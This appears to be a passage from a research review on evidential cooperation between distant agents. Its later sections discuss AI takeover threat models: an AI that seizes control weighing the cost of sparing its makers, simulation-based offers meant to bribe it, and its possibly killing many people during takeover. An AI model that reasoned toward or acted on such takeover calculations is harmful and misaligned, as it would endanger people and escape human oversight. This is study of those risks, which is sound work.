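The difference arises because the Pareto frontier is curved. Suppose each party can get at most 1, and the frontier is a quarter circle, the shape Treutlein uses for diminishing returns. Moving the disagreement point to (0.25, 0.75) guarantees each party its share of the power, and the ordinary rule divides whatever is left. On a straight frontier, nothing would be left, and both methods would give 0.25 and 0.75. On the quarter circle, the weak party gets the following payoffs, compared with 0.71 if the two had equal power.

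| | Explicit weights | Moved disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The weak party's payoff depends much more on the choice of rule when the agents use weights. Haake and Streck show that a party does better under the weighted Nash solution than under the weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if its weight is below a threshold. The threshold depends on which outcome maximises the sum of the parties' utilities when each is scaled from 0 to 1. If the feasible utilities form a quarter circle, the threshold is one half.

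A larger weight may also make no difference. In another of Streck's examples, the frontier has a kink where both parties get 0.75. If the first party has two-thirds of the weight, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to give it 0.86 and the other party 0.43, but the Nash solution stays at the kink. The first party would need more than three-quarters of the weight to get more than 0.75 under the Nash solution.

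Streck concludes that there is no neutral way to take unequal power into account. Haake and Streck suggest that their results could help a planner choose a rule for unequally powerful parties, but distant agents have no planner. To weight the bargain by power, they would have to arrive separately at the same rule, the same measure of power and the same way of applying it. If they might differ on any of these, even a party that weights would favour could have reason to prefer the unweighted rule.

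## Whether influence reaches across a gap in capability

So far, both sides of a deal have usually had some influence over each other. It is less clear that they would if one were a far better reasoner. A pocket calculator is good evidence about a supercomputer's answer to a sum, but a strong reasoner may decide whether to help a stranger in a way that a weak one could not follow. The argument that the weak one's choice still bears on the strong one's has three premises:

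1. Both face a choice of the same abstract kind.
2. Both settle it by similar reasoning.
3. The similarity survives the strong agent's extra thought.

If all three hold, a weak agent that decides to cooperate has evidence that the strong one will too. A deal also needs the strong agent to have influence over the weak one, because Finnveden's condition for two agents multiplies their influences, and the product is zero if either is zero.

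### The same kind of choice

Agents of very different capability seldom have the same options. One may be deciding how to use a small donation and the other how to use a galaxy. Finnveden therefore compared general procedures instead of specific options. Simpler resolutions, such as being more willing to promote other agents' values or avoiding serious damage to them, would also mean much the same to both agents.

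*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, defends a similar idea. The relevant choice is a commitment to do one's best from now on for the combined values of everyone one cooperates with through ECL. For this commitment to link very different agents, it must be natural enough to occur to many of them, they must be able to make it, and they must be in reasonably similar positions when they consider it. If these conditions hold, it doesn't matter how different their concrete options are.

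A comment published with those answers questions whether the agents' positions would be similar. Intending to help others does not force one's future self to do it. An agent that makes the commitment and later gets a chance to do something much better for others than for itself still has to decide, and it knows that its earlier resolution does not bind it. In the commenter's view, its choice bears on what similar agents do in similar concrete situations, but not on whether anyone made the general commitment. A person could try weaker methods, such as spending time among people with other values, but these fall well short of the full commitment, and the more specific they are, the fewer agents face the same choice.

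The problem is worse when one agent can commit more firmly than the other. A program that can rewrite its own code may be able to bind itself completely, while a human can only make a resolution that may lapse. Their choices would then differ even when described in the most abstract terms, and the human's resolution would be weaker evidence about the program's commitment.

The agents may also disagree about what counts as not cooperating. Suppose Bob can pay $1 to give Alice $10, give her $1 at no cost to himself, or give her nothing. Alice might think his default is to give her the free dollar, while he thinks it is to give her nothing. If her influence over him is 0.5, the most she should pay for his cooperation is $4.50 under her view of the default and $5 under his. This gap is small enough to leave most deals possible, but it makes it harder for the two to arrive at the same terms. *Evidential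 Cooperation in Large Worlds* concludes that such differences reduce the value of ECL without making it irrelevant, though the paper mentions unpublished work that argues the opposite.

### Similar reasoning and shared values

Two agents can face the same choice and still approach it differently. Finnveden's argument for his procedure is meant to persuade weak and strong agents alike, whereas DiGiovanni suspects that agents with the same values are much more closely linked. DiGiovanni's doubts about ECL concern humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too. He later wrote that his case "basically holds up", but that he considered other topics more important.

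Finnveden and DiGiovanni could both be right. An argument may persuade agents of every kind, while agents with similar values respond to it more similarly than agents with different values. For large groups, a deal depends on how an agent's influence over the other group compares with its influence over its own group. The combined leverage of the paperclip and staple makers was 6, so they can make a deal only if influence between the groups is at least about 41 per cent of influence within them, assuming the ratio is the same on both sides. In Finnveden's example it was 50 per cent. If DiGiovanni is right and the true figure is far lower, the deal fails even though every agent has some influence over every other.

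A gap in capability can change this ratio too, but only if it coincides with the difference in values. Suppose an agent has an influence of 0.4 over others with the same values and capability. A difference in values halves this, and a difference in capability reduces it to a tenth. The table compares two ways of dividing weak and strong agents between the groups.

| | Influence within a group | Influence between groups | Combined leverage needed |
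|---|---|---|---|
| Each group is half weak, half strong | 0.22 | 0.11 | 4 |
| Paperclip makers all weak, staple makers all strong | 0.4 | 0.02 | 400 |

When both groups have the same mix of strong and weak agents, the capability gap weakens influence within and between the groups by the same proportion, so it cancels out. This holds even if the strong agents in both groups can give a thousand times as much as the weak ones. But if all the strong agents have one set of values and all the weak agents have the other, the combined leverage has to be a hundred times greater.

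*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* points out that it isn't clear whether functional decision theory's logical connection between exact copies extends to near-copies. This may be a further difficulty for agents who follow the theory, since a weak reasoner and a strong one differ more than near-copies do.

### Whether the links are too fragile

Two agents' choices may not be linked even if the agents reason by similar methods. If both accept evidential reasoning, they must also respond to evidence in much the same way and have compatible evidence, or they may reach different conclusions about whether their choices are linked at all. This is difficult for humans because their reasoning is unstable. Someone who hears the same argument on two different days, from different people and in different moods, may draw different conclusions from it. If her choice is only loosely linked to the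 one she would have made yesterday, it seems doubtful that it is linked to the choice of a much more capable stranger.

The links that do exist may also tend to connect agents with similar values. Animals that look and behave alike usually do so because of common descent, not convergent evolution. Two agents that reason almost identically may likewise do so because they share an origin, such as the same genes, experiences or design, which would also have shaped their values. Oesterheld took the opposite view, that goals are largely separate from reasoning.

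These two arguments affect the feasibility conditions differently. For two single agents, any weakening of the link makes the conditions harder to meet. If both influences fall by half, the combined leverage has to be four times as great. For large groups, fragility alone leaves the conditions unchanged, because it also weakens influence over agents with the same values. It prevents a deal only if it breaks links between the groups more often than links within them, which the argument from common origins is meant to show. That argument is strongest for an agent's near-copies. In a large universe, many agents who share her values may have origins no more like hers than those of her trading partners.

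Fragility can also prevent a deal by making it hard to tell what one's partners want. Suppose the paperclip makers identify the right partners' values only a quarter of the time, and their help is worthless the rest of the time. The combined leverage then drops from 6 to 1.5. With the ratios in Finnveden's example, this lowers the product in the condition from 1.5 to 0.375, so there is no deal. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests a possible way around this problem. Even if an agent is linked to only a narrow set of others, their values might be typical of a broader set that is easier to study, such as all civilisations that arose by evolution.

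A weak agent that thinks it has one chance in a thousand of influencing each of a billion strong agents could be in either of two situations. If the chances are independent, it can be almost certain of influencing about a million of them. If it influences either all of them or none, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it influences none. The average is a million in both cases, but the second resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates a decision. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers the all-or-nothing case unlikely unless one is already very confident in causal decision theory. But a gap in capability could be another reason to expect it, because if extra thought leads one strong agent to abandon this way of reasoning, it may well lead the others to do the same.

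### Knowing too much to have influence

More thought could lead a strong agent to change how it decides. Even if its method stays the same, more thought can remove its influence, because an agent that follows EDT has no influence over what it already knows. If Bob knows that Alice cooperates, the probability that she does is 1 whether or not he cooperates, so he has no influence over her. An agent that simulates its predictor in Newcomb's problem loses the million for the same reason.

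Bob's influence over Alice's choice shrinks as he learns more about what she will choose, and eventually disappears. Suppose Bob thinks Alice has a 75 per cent chance of cooperating if he does and a 25 per cent chance if he doesn't. He then gets a forecast of her choice that is equally accurate whatever either of them chooses. The last column assumes Alice's influence over him stays at 0.5.

| Accuracy of Bob's forecast | Bob's influence over Alice | Combined leverage needed |
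|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 0.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 9.3 |
| 99% | 0.026 | 77 |
| 100% | 0 | no amount is enough |

The loss of influence is one-sided. Alice can't predict Bob, so her choice may still be evidence about his. But as Bob gets better at predicting Alice, he has less reason to help her, since whether she helps him doesn't depend on what he does. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* gives the example of distant superintelligences that already know everything about our actions and so have nothing left to influence.

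Other kinds of learning are harmless on average. Finnveden separates evidence about what another agent chooses from evidence about how closely two agents are linked. Let e stand for whatever Bob learns. If each possible e is equally likely whether he cooperates or not, then:

average over e of [P(Alice cooperates if Bob does, given e) − P(Alice cooperates if Bob does not, given e)] = c_BA

This follows because averaging a conditional probability over everything Bob might learn gives back the original probability. His influence may turn out higher or lower than he thought, but he can't expect it to fall. The forecast doesn't meet the condition. At 90 per cent accuracy, it predicts that Alice will cooperate 70 per cent of the time if Bob cooperates and 30 per cent of the time if he doesn't.

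Agents should therefore pay for evidence about their links if it is cheap and could change their decision. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3, and a test will show whether their influence over each other is 0.5 or 0.1. Both results are equally likely. Without the test, each has an average influence of 0.3 and expects to lose 10 cents by paying. If both take the test and pay only when the influence is 0.5, each expects to gain 25 cents, less the cost of the test. Evidence can thus make a deal possible when the average influence is too weak to support one. A strong agent might use its extra thought to find out which weak agents reason as it does, provided it doesn't also work out what they will choose.

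### Influence in one direction

Finnveden also asks what evidence agents should seek when influence runs only one way. He returns to the circle in which each agent can pay $1 to send $3 to another. Alice has influence only over Bob, Bob only over Carol, and Carol only over Alice. Alice therefore pays Carol, because doing so is evidence that Bob pays Alice.

Each influence of 0.5 now reflects uncertainty about whether the true value is 1 or 0, which are equally likely. An agent can pay 10 cents to find out which it is for one pair. The table shows what Alice can expect from three policies, given that her choice of policy is evidence that Bob chooses the matching one.

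| Alice pays Carol | Average payment | Average received through her influence | Gain after any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Only if Alice has influence over Bob | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Only if Carol has influence over Alice | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Before paying, Alice does better to check whether Carol has influence over her than whether she has influence over Bob, though the latter may seem more natural. If Alice checks whether Carol has influence over her, Bob checks whether Alice has influence over him, and he withholds the money only when her choice did not affect his. If she instead checks whether she has influence over Bob, he checks whether he has influence over Carol, and half the time he finds that he doesn't and sends Alice nothing. Finnveden found it puzzling that agents should care so little about whom they can influence, and said he would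 welcome more insight.

A strong agent may therefore have reason to help a weak one over which it has no influence. The product for that pair is zero, but the strong agent might influence a third agent, which in turn influences the weak one. Such a circle works only if at least one agent in it is still uncertain what the weak agent will choose, because a strong agent that already knows has no influence over the weak one. Finnveden notes that an infinite line of agents could have the same effect as a circle.

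### Keeping links from before

A strong agent could also act on the correlations it had with other agents before it learned so much. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent that can design its successor would want the successor to help the agents whose decisions were correlated with the original agent's when it chose the design. The successor would also look for evidence about who those agents were. A weak agent might then influence a strong one because the two were alike when the strong one settled its policy.

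The same reasoning implies that if two agents become similar only after one has fixed its policy, the similarity gives the other no influence over that policy. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each design a successor, and each successor can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can build one that always refuses, or one that cooperates when doing so is good evidence that the other successor will too. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob builds the cooperative kind, and that two cooperative successors would almost certainly act alike. A cooperative successor would therefore expect to gain about $4 by cooperating. But Alice's choice of design is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do, so she builds the one that refuses and saves the dollar.

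Learning about one's own position can also end a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50 per cent chance of becoming powerful, and both expect to gain from a deal in which whoever becomes powerful helps the other. Once Bob learns that he is the powerful one, he has nothing to gain from the deal, so it would hold only if he had committed to it while he was still uncertain. A strong agent may have learned of its advantage long before it considers whether to commit.

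*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that updateless choice might help with lost influence. A strong agent that chose its policy before learning what weak agents do would still count their choices as linked to its own. DiGiovanni doubts that an agent has reason to honour such a policy once it knows more. In an exchange about a similar problem, he argued that what the later self has learned changes its incentives, even if a firm commitment would have benefited the earlier self. If he is right, the third premise depends on whether the strong agent bound itself to the policy before learning what weak agents do.

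### Estimates that nothing can check

All of these calculations need estimates of influence, and there may be no fact that makes one estimate right. If Alice cooperates, nobody learns what Bob would have done if she had refused. For some physical events, one can calculate what would have happened otherwise. But if Alice is a deterministic program that cooperates, it is mathematically impossible for her to refuse, and asking what Bob would do if she did is like asking what else would be true if 7 were even.

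To answer questions about cases that never arise, agents can only use rules of thumb that worked on questions they could check. Greater capability would correct an agent's mistakes about actual mathematics, because proofs and calculations would expose them, but it would do much less to correct the agent's guesses about cases that never arise. Two very capable agents could therefore agree on every mathematical fact they had tested and still disagree about how closely their choices are linked. How far they would differ in practice is an open question.

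Such a disagreement can persist because it prevents the test that would settle it. Suppose Alice considers committing to cooperate, predicts that Bob would respond badly, and decides against it. Bob would have predicted that he'd cooperate in return. Neither prediction is tested, because Alice never makes the commitment. Logical inductors with unfortunate starting beliefs can repeat this pattern forever, even as their beliefs about real mathematics keep improving. They could escape by occasionally cooperating at random, but random moves can also disrupt cooperation that already works. Agents without contact have even less to learn from, because they never see what the other actually did.

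Disagreement of this kind doesn't rule out every deal, since the feasibility conditions use each side's own estimates. If weak agents estimate every link to be ten times as strong as strong agents do, the condition for large groups is unchanged, because each side's estimates appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator. Disagreement causes problems when it concerns the strength of links between groups relative to links within them. Deals between two single agents are more easily disrupted. In the example where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, suppose each puts their own influence at 0.5. If Bob wrongly believes that Alice puts hers at 0.9, he calculates a transfer of $1.84, which is less than the $2 she needs, so a feasible deal fails.

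Disagreement can occasionally improve a deal. In the earlier example, a test shows whether influence is 0.5 or 0.1. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.5, while Bob thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. If both pay only when the test shows 0.5, Alice expects 5 cents and Bob 25, before the cost of the test. If Bob instead pays when it shows 0.1, Alice expects 17 cents and Bob still expects 25. They are in effect betting on the result. Finnveden points out that both must know about the disagreement and still disagree, which in theory agents who started from the same beliefs would not do.

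Agents on the same side who disagree about a link could average their estimates, but they could do better by comparing the rules of thumb behind them. They would test both sets of rules on many mathematical questions with checkable answers, then use the rules that predicted best to estimate the link. With logical inductors, which combine the bets of many simple predictors, they could pick the most successful predictors from each inductor and combine their bets. But a predictor may have succeeded only because the others in its inductor were poor, so it is more reliable, though it takes more computation, to run all the predictors together from the start on everything that either inductor has observed.

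This method assumes that rules which succeed on checkable questions also work well on uncheckable ones. It must not reveal what the third agent will do, because that would end the influence the agents were trying to estimate.

The method is much harder to use when a weak agent and a strong one can't talk. Each would have to reconstruct the other's rules of thumb, and both would have to combine the two sets in the same way. The strong agent might manage this, but its answer would help the weak agent only if the weak agent could predict it. The weak agent probably couldn't run the strong one's rules, so it would have to guess the combined estimate using the rules of thumb that were in dispute.

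## Whether a weak civilisation could bargain with a superintelligence

Suppose a civilisation builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in every field, and loses control of it. The AI wants as many paperclips as possible and can take everything its makers own. The poorer side's stock limited the trade between Alice and Bob, and here the poorer side has none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep promises to people who couldn't punish it for breaking them.

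Sparing its makers might take very little of an AI's resources, but that alone gives the AI no reason to do it, so someone would have to provide an incentive. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

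### Payment from elsewhere

The payment could come from civilisations that kept control of their own AI. The argument has four premises:

1. Some civilisations much like the losing one keep control and end up with vast resources.
2. They can tell how an AI like the one that took over would behave.
3. The AI values what they would pay, or cannot rule out that they are simulating it.
4. Sparing the weak costs the AI less than it can expect to receive.

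Matolcsi (2024) turns this into a plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. A successful civilisation simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI, and watches what happens when an AI takes over. To pass the test, the AI must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave the people unharmed and alter its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The civilisation gives an AI that passes ten real planets, and gives one that fails a server to run on at best.

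An AI in the real world can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. It should therefore spare Earth if it thinks the chance that it is simulated is above 1 in 11. Matolcsi requires the AI to change its code before it is capable enough to investigate whether it is simulated. Even if it later conquers the rest of the universe and becomes certain that it is real, it will still be bound to spare Earth. Demski's agent similarly protected itself from its own later knowledge by choosing a policy early.

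The simulations may not be essential. An AI that wants paperclips to exist anywhere would accept paperclips made in a distant universe, and whoever rewards it would only need to predict its behaviour accurately. Such an AI would value ten planets from each of a million simulations no more than ten million planets given on the basis of a single prediction. Matolcsi agrees, but he would run the simulations anyway, in case the first AI to take over doesn't reason like this.

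Parties offering resources in a bargain might also have far more of them than anyone in our universe. Wei Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, points out that if much richer universes contain simulations of ours, or beings there predict our decisions, what we decide affects what happens there. Dai wanted a superintelligence descended from us to look for such universes, and warned that a long chain of reasoning that no observation can check could easily contain a mistake. A civilisation that has lost control of its AI would depend on that AI to get this reasoning right.

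*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a more general form of the same influence. The "cosmic host" consists of whichever beings' preferences dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilisations or superintelligences. They could influence a region they can't reach by making their conduct elsewhere depend on how they expect its inhabitants to act. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would understand what the host wanted, and the reasons to comply, better than humans do. In that respect, the AI's greater capability might help its makers. But the host's norms need not favour the weak. Bostrom includes giving more votes to more powerful civilisations among the conceivable ways of weighting votes on those norms.

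### What it would cost

The AI's main loss from sparing Earth may come from delay. If it didn't care about the inhabitants, it could turn the whole planet into factories and launch its probes sooner. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that about 1 part in 5 billion of the reachable universe passes out of reach each year. Allowing for alien civilisations that might be expanding towards us, he estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most 1 part in 100 million of the reachable universe, a share equivalent to $1,700 of Arnault's fortune.

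To see how large an offer this would take, suppose one in ten similar civilisations keeps control, the other nine lose it to AIs, and all ten winners end up with equal resources. The figures below are in billionths of each winner's resources.

1. Each of the nine AIs gives up 10 by sparing its makers.
2. The successful civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of being willing to pay. If it is, it spends 1,000 (a millionth of what it has) on the goals of AIs that spare their makers.
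3. The average payment is therefore 500, or about 56 for each AI.
4. Each AI gains about 46 by sparing its makers.

The ratio of gain to loss is the same whether or not the AIs want the same thing. If all nine want paperclips, each counts the whole payment of 500 as a gain, but it also counts as a loss the 90 that the nine give up between them.

The next table shows how much a successful civilisation must offer for the AIs to break even, if there is still a 50 per cent chance that it will hand over what it offered.

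| Civilisations that keep control | Payment needed, as a share of resources |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 505,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 50 |
| 1 in a billion | 20 times what it has |

### Whether enough civilisations keep control

In the discussion of Matolcsi's essay, Soares argued that successful civilisations could be far too rare to offer much to those that fail. He used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the universe into branches. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of keeping control need not think that it does so in 20 per cent of the branches, because the outcome may already be nearly certain and the 20 per cent may only reflect ignorance about which outcome it is. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, successful branches have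 a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². Even if the successful civilisations gave up everything they had, they could barely secure a single star for those that failed.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that Soares's career was evidence for a higher figure. Whether a particular person is born depends on very small chance events. If one researcher's work lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, successful branches should have at least roughly that much weight. By the table's reasoning, they still couldn't offer enough to make up for a year's delay, as Greenblatt acknowledged. But if sparing the losers meant giving up only one star, each successful branch would need to offer just 1 part in 2 trillion.

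Matolcsi also saw no reason to count only the branches that split off from today onwards. Civilisations that diverged from ours 200 years ago could contribute too, if they were similar enough to come up with the same plan. Soares agreed that 75 chance events could make a great difference over 50 years, because they would change who was born. However, the earlier the split, the more doomed civilisations the successful ones have to consider, and the less reason they have to care about ours in particular.

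Soares also worried that the payers would waste most of their resources on civilisations that never existed, because they couldn't tell which ones had really lost control of an AI. He withdrew this argument after a private discussion with Matolcsi. The payers could wait until real aliens nearby were about to lose control of an AI, and test that AI. They could also simulate invented civilisations, if they did so convincingly. AIs that couldn't tell whether they were in a simulation would control more resources overall by accepting such offers.

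### Rival buyers

The AI might get better offers. Soares suggested that an AI in another universe could offer to make paperclips in exchange for staples. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the AI that took over could later run its own simulations to reward young AIs for ignoring their makers, and would have far more resources for this than the few successful civilisations.

Matolcsi gave much the same answer to both. Rewarding the simulated AIs takes more resources than running the simulations. An AI that values every planet equally has no reason to give more than one planet to gain one, whereas people who love Earth might give ten for it. He accepts that there could be so many possible simulators with different aims that an AI would stop trying to please any of them. He thinks this is unlikely, because the successful descendants of a species like ours are an obvious guess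 for who would simulate this moment in history.

Some AIs would accept much less. If an AI wanted only to survive, Matolcsi would guarantee its survival in return for handing power to a successor that shared human values, and offer it a 50 per cent chance of survival if it only spared the humans. But other simulators could make such an AI similar offers, and he came to think this part of the plan was less likely to work. Bostrom suggests it might be technically easier to give an AI goals that limited resources can satisfy than to align it fully with human wishes.

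### Whether the winners would pay

Giving up ten planets to save one is a bad bargain for a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, wherever it is. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that successful civilisations could more easily recreate Earth in their own universe. Finnveden notes in *Implications of ECL* that ECL would lead an AI to spare its makers only if some distant agents specifically wanted to preserve such civilisations and preferred this to other uses of the resources.

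A few such agents might be enough. Matolcsi points out that if the 8 billion people now alive shared the reachable universe equally, 80 of them would own enough to make up for one AI's delay. In the example where one civilisation in ten succeeds, about 1,440 people would have to give up their shares.

Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance because he feared that once he was safe he would lose interest in rescuing anyone. Dai doubted that anything people do today could bind them later, and compared the plan to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune on action figures. Dai replied that this seems trivial only because extra money is worth less and less to people today. The same fraction would matter much more to future utilitarians who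 could turn every extra galaxy into more of what they value. Such doubts don't necessarily rule out a deal, but they increase how much must be offered. If the chance that the promise would be kept fell from 50 per cent to 5, those willing to keep it would have to offer ten times as much.

### Whether the AI would accept

Soares argued that the number of simulations shouldn't sway an AI that cares about the world beyond its own senses. One that cared only about its own experiences might treat the plan as a threat and ignore it. Matolcsi tries to avoid this by ensuring that every AI he simulates, including those that refuse, is better off for having existed. He concedes that an AI might simply not take the simulation argument seriously. Another critic thought that people are confused about how to reason from their own place in the world, and were assuming that a superintelligence would share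 that confusion.

Greenblatt observed that the AI makes most of its sacrifices during and just after its takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilisations will do. If the rewards those civilisations would offer don't affect its early choices, they have no reason to reward those choices. A binding promise from them might help, because the AI would then have less to predict. Habryka added that a slower takeover not only loses the AI some galaxies but also gives someone else time to build a rival AI.

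Even if the AI accepts the deal, it may kill many people first. Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the deaths, but losing a few planets is negligible next to a better chance of winning the universe, so the deal wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons if they helped it take over. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise gives outside compensation as one reason an AI might keep humans alive, but also describes how it might kill many of them because that would help it take over.

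### Who is bargaining

In all of this, the losing civilisation does nothing after its defeat. Matolcsi argued that its decisions still count, because its willingness to give something in return if it wins is evidence that others are willing too. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue someone and claims part of the credit because he would have done the same if he were big and strong.

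The comparison is less apt if the decision comes before anyone knows who will win. Matolcsi later said he would describe his plan as insurance. Young civilisations that don't know their chances would resolve to rescue one another, and those that succeeded would give some of their resources to do so. In the example above, a civilisation that joined would have a 10 per cent chance of having to give a millionth of its resources and a 90 per cent chance of needing rescue. It contributes its resolve to give, which has value only while it might still win. The arrangement has the same weakness as the deal in which Bob later discovers that he is the powerful one. A successful civilisation no longer needs insurance, so it gives the resources only if it bound itself earlier or still thinks it should.

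One critic objected that by this reasoning people should be kind to crows, in case the descendants of crows rule some other part of the universe and are running our world as a test. Matolcsi agreed that people should treat animals well, but thought the argument was much weaker for animals, because crows have never hoped that their descendants would reward other species for sparing crows, whereas some members of a successful human civilisation would remember being afraid for their families.

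Soares came to think of the scheme as a sale to aliens. The aliens could introduce themselves to the AI and buy its makers, or stored copies of the makers' minds, instead of hiding behind a simulation and giving two stars for one. He expected many such buyers to act from kindness or for purposes of their own. People who say they would rescue other species don't usually make this conditional on whether those species would have rescued them. He conceded that the share of buyers who were honouring an agreement would not be vanishingly small. To the extent that the buyers are merely kind or curious, the AI's makers have made no bargain and have no say in what happens to them.

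Habryka objected that trade can't increase the total share of the multiverse that people like us control. Successful civilisations can gain some share in places where others failed, but only by giving up some of their share elsewhere. The total still depends on how often civilisations keep control in the first place.

### What a weak civilisation can do beforehand

A civilisation that may lose control of its AI can still influence how that AI will treat others. For example, it could try to avoid giving the AI spiteful values or to keep it from making rash early commitments. Under ECL, doing this is evidence that distant civilisations do the same. Finnveden roughly estimates how much this adds to the value of such work in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*.

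In his model, a civilisation can either benefit its own values by x units or benefit the values of a randomly chosen civilisation by 1 unit. Let vᵢ be the overlap between its values and those of civilisation i, from 0 to 1, and let f be the average overlap. Let cᵢ be its influence over civilisation i. Then:

- Without ECL, helping a random civilisation is worth f, so it is the better choice if x is less than f.
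- With ECL, a civilisation that helps itself has evidence that others help themselves, which is worth x × Σcᵢvᵢ.
- If it helps a random civilisation instead, it has evidence that others do likewise, which is worth f × Σcᵢ.

ECL therefore multiplies the value of helping others, relative to helping oneself, by Σcᵢ / Σcᵢvᵢ. This can also be written as:

1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f

Here a is the average influence over other civilisations, weighted by how far they share one's values, and b is the average weighted by how far they don't.

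Finnveden guesses that f is about 18 per cent. He gives a one-third chance that his values will turn out to be simple ones that a third of evolved civilisations share, and otherwise assumes an overlap of 10 per cent. He takes b/a to be about a third, though he says he feels clueless about it. These figures give a multiplier of about 2.5. He suspects that with much more thought he would settle on a multiplier between 1.5 and 10. The table applies his formula to other values.

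| Average overlap (f) | b/a = 0.1 | b/a = 1/3 | b/a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 7.3 | 20 |
| 18% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |

ECL matters most to a civilisation that shares few values with others but has a lot of influence over them. If DiGiovanni is right that choices are linked mainly between agents with the same values, b/a is small and ECL adds little. The model also assumes that other civilisations face a similar choice, which Finnveden calls a bit shaky. The model measures only how much ECL multiplies the value of this work, not how valuable the work was without ECL.

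The estimate leaves out civilisations that care only about their own surroundings, and those that have lost control to an AI. Finnveden thinks that including the AIs would at most double the value of the work. He doesn't expect them to greatly outnumber evolved civilisations, and he thinks the case for cooperating with the AIs through ECL is weaker.
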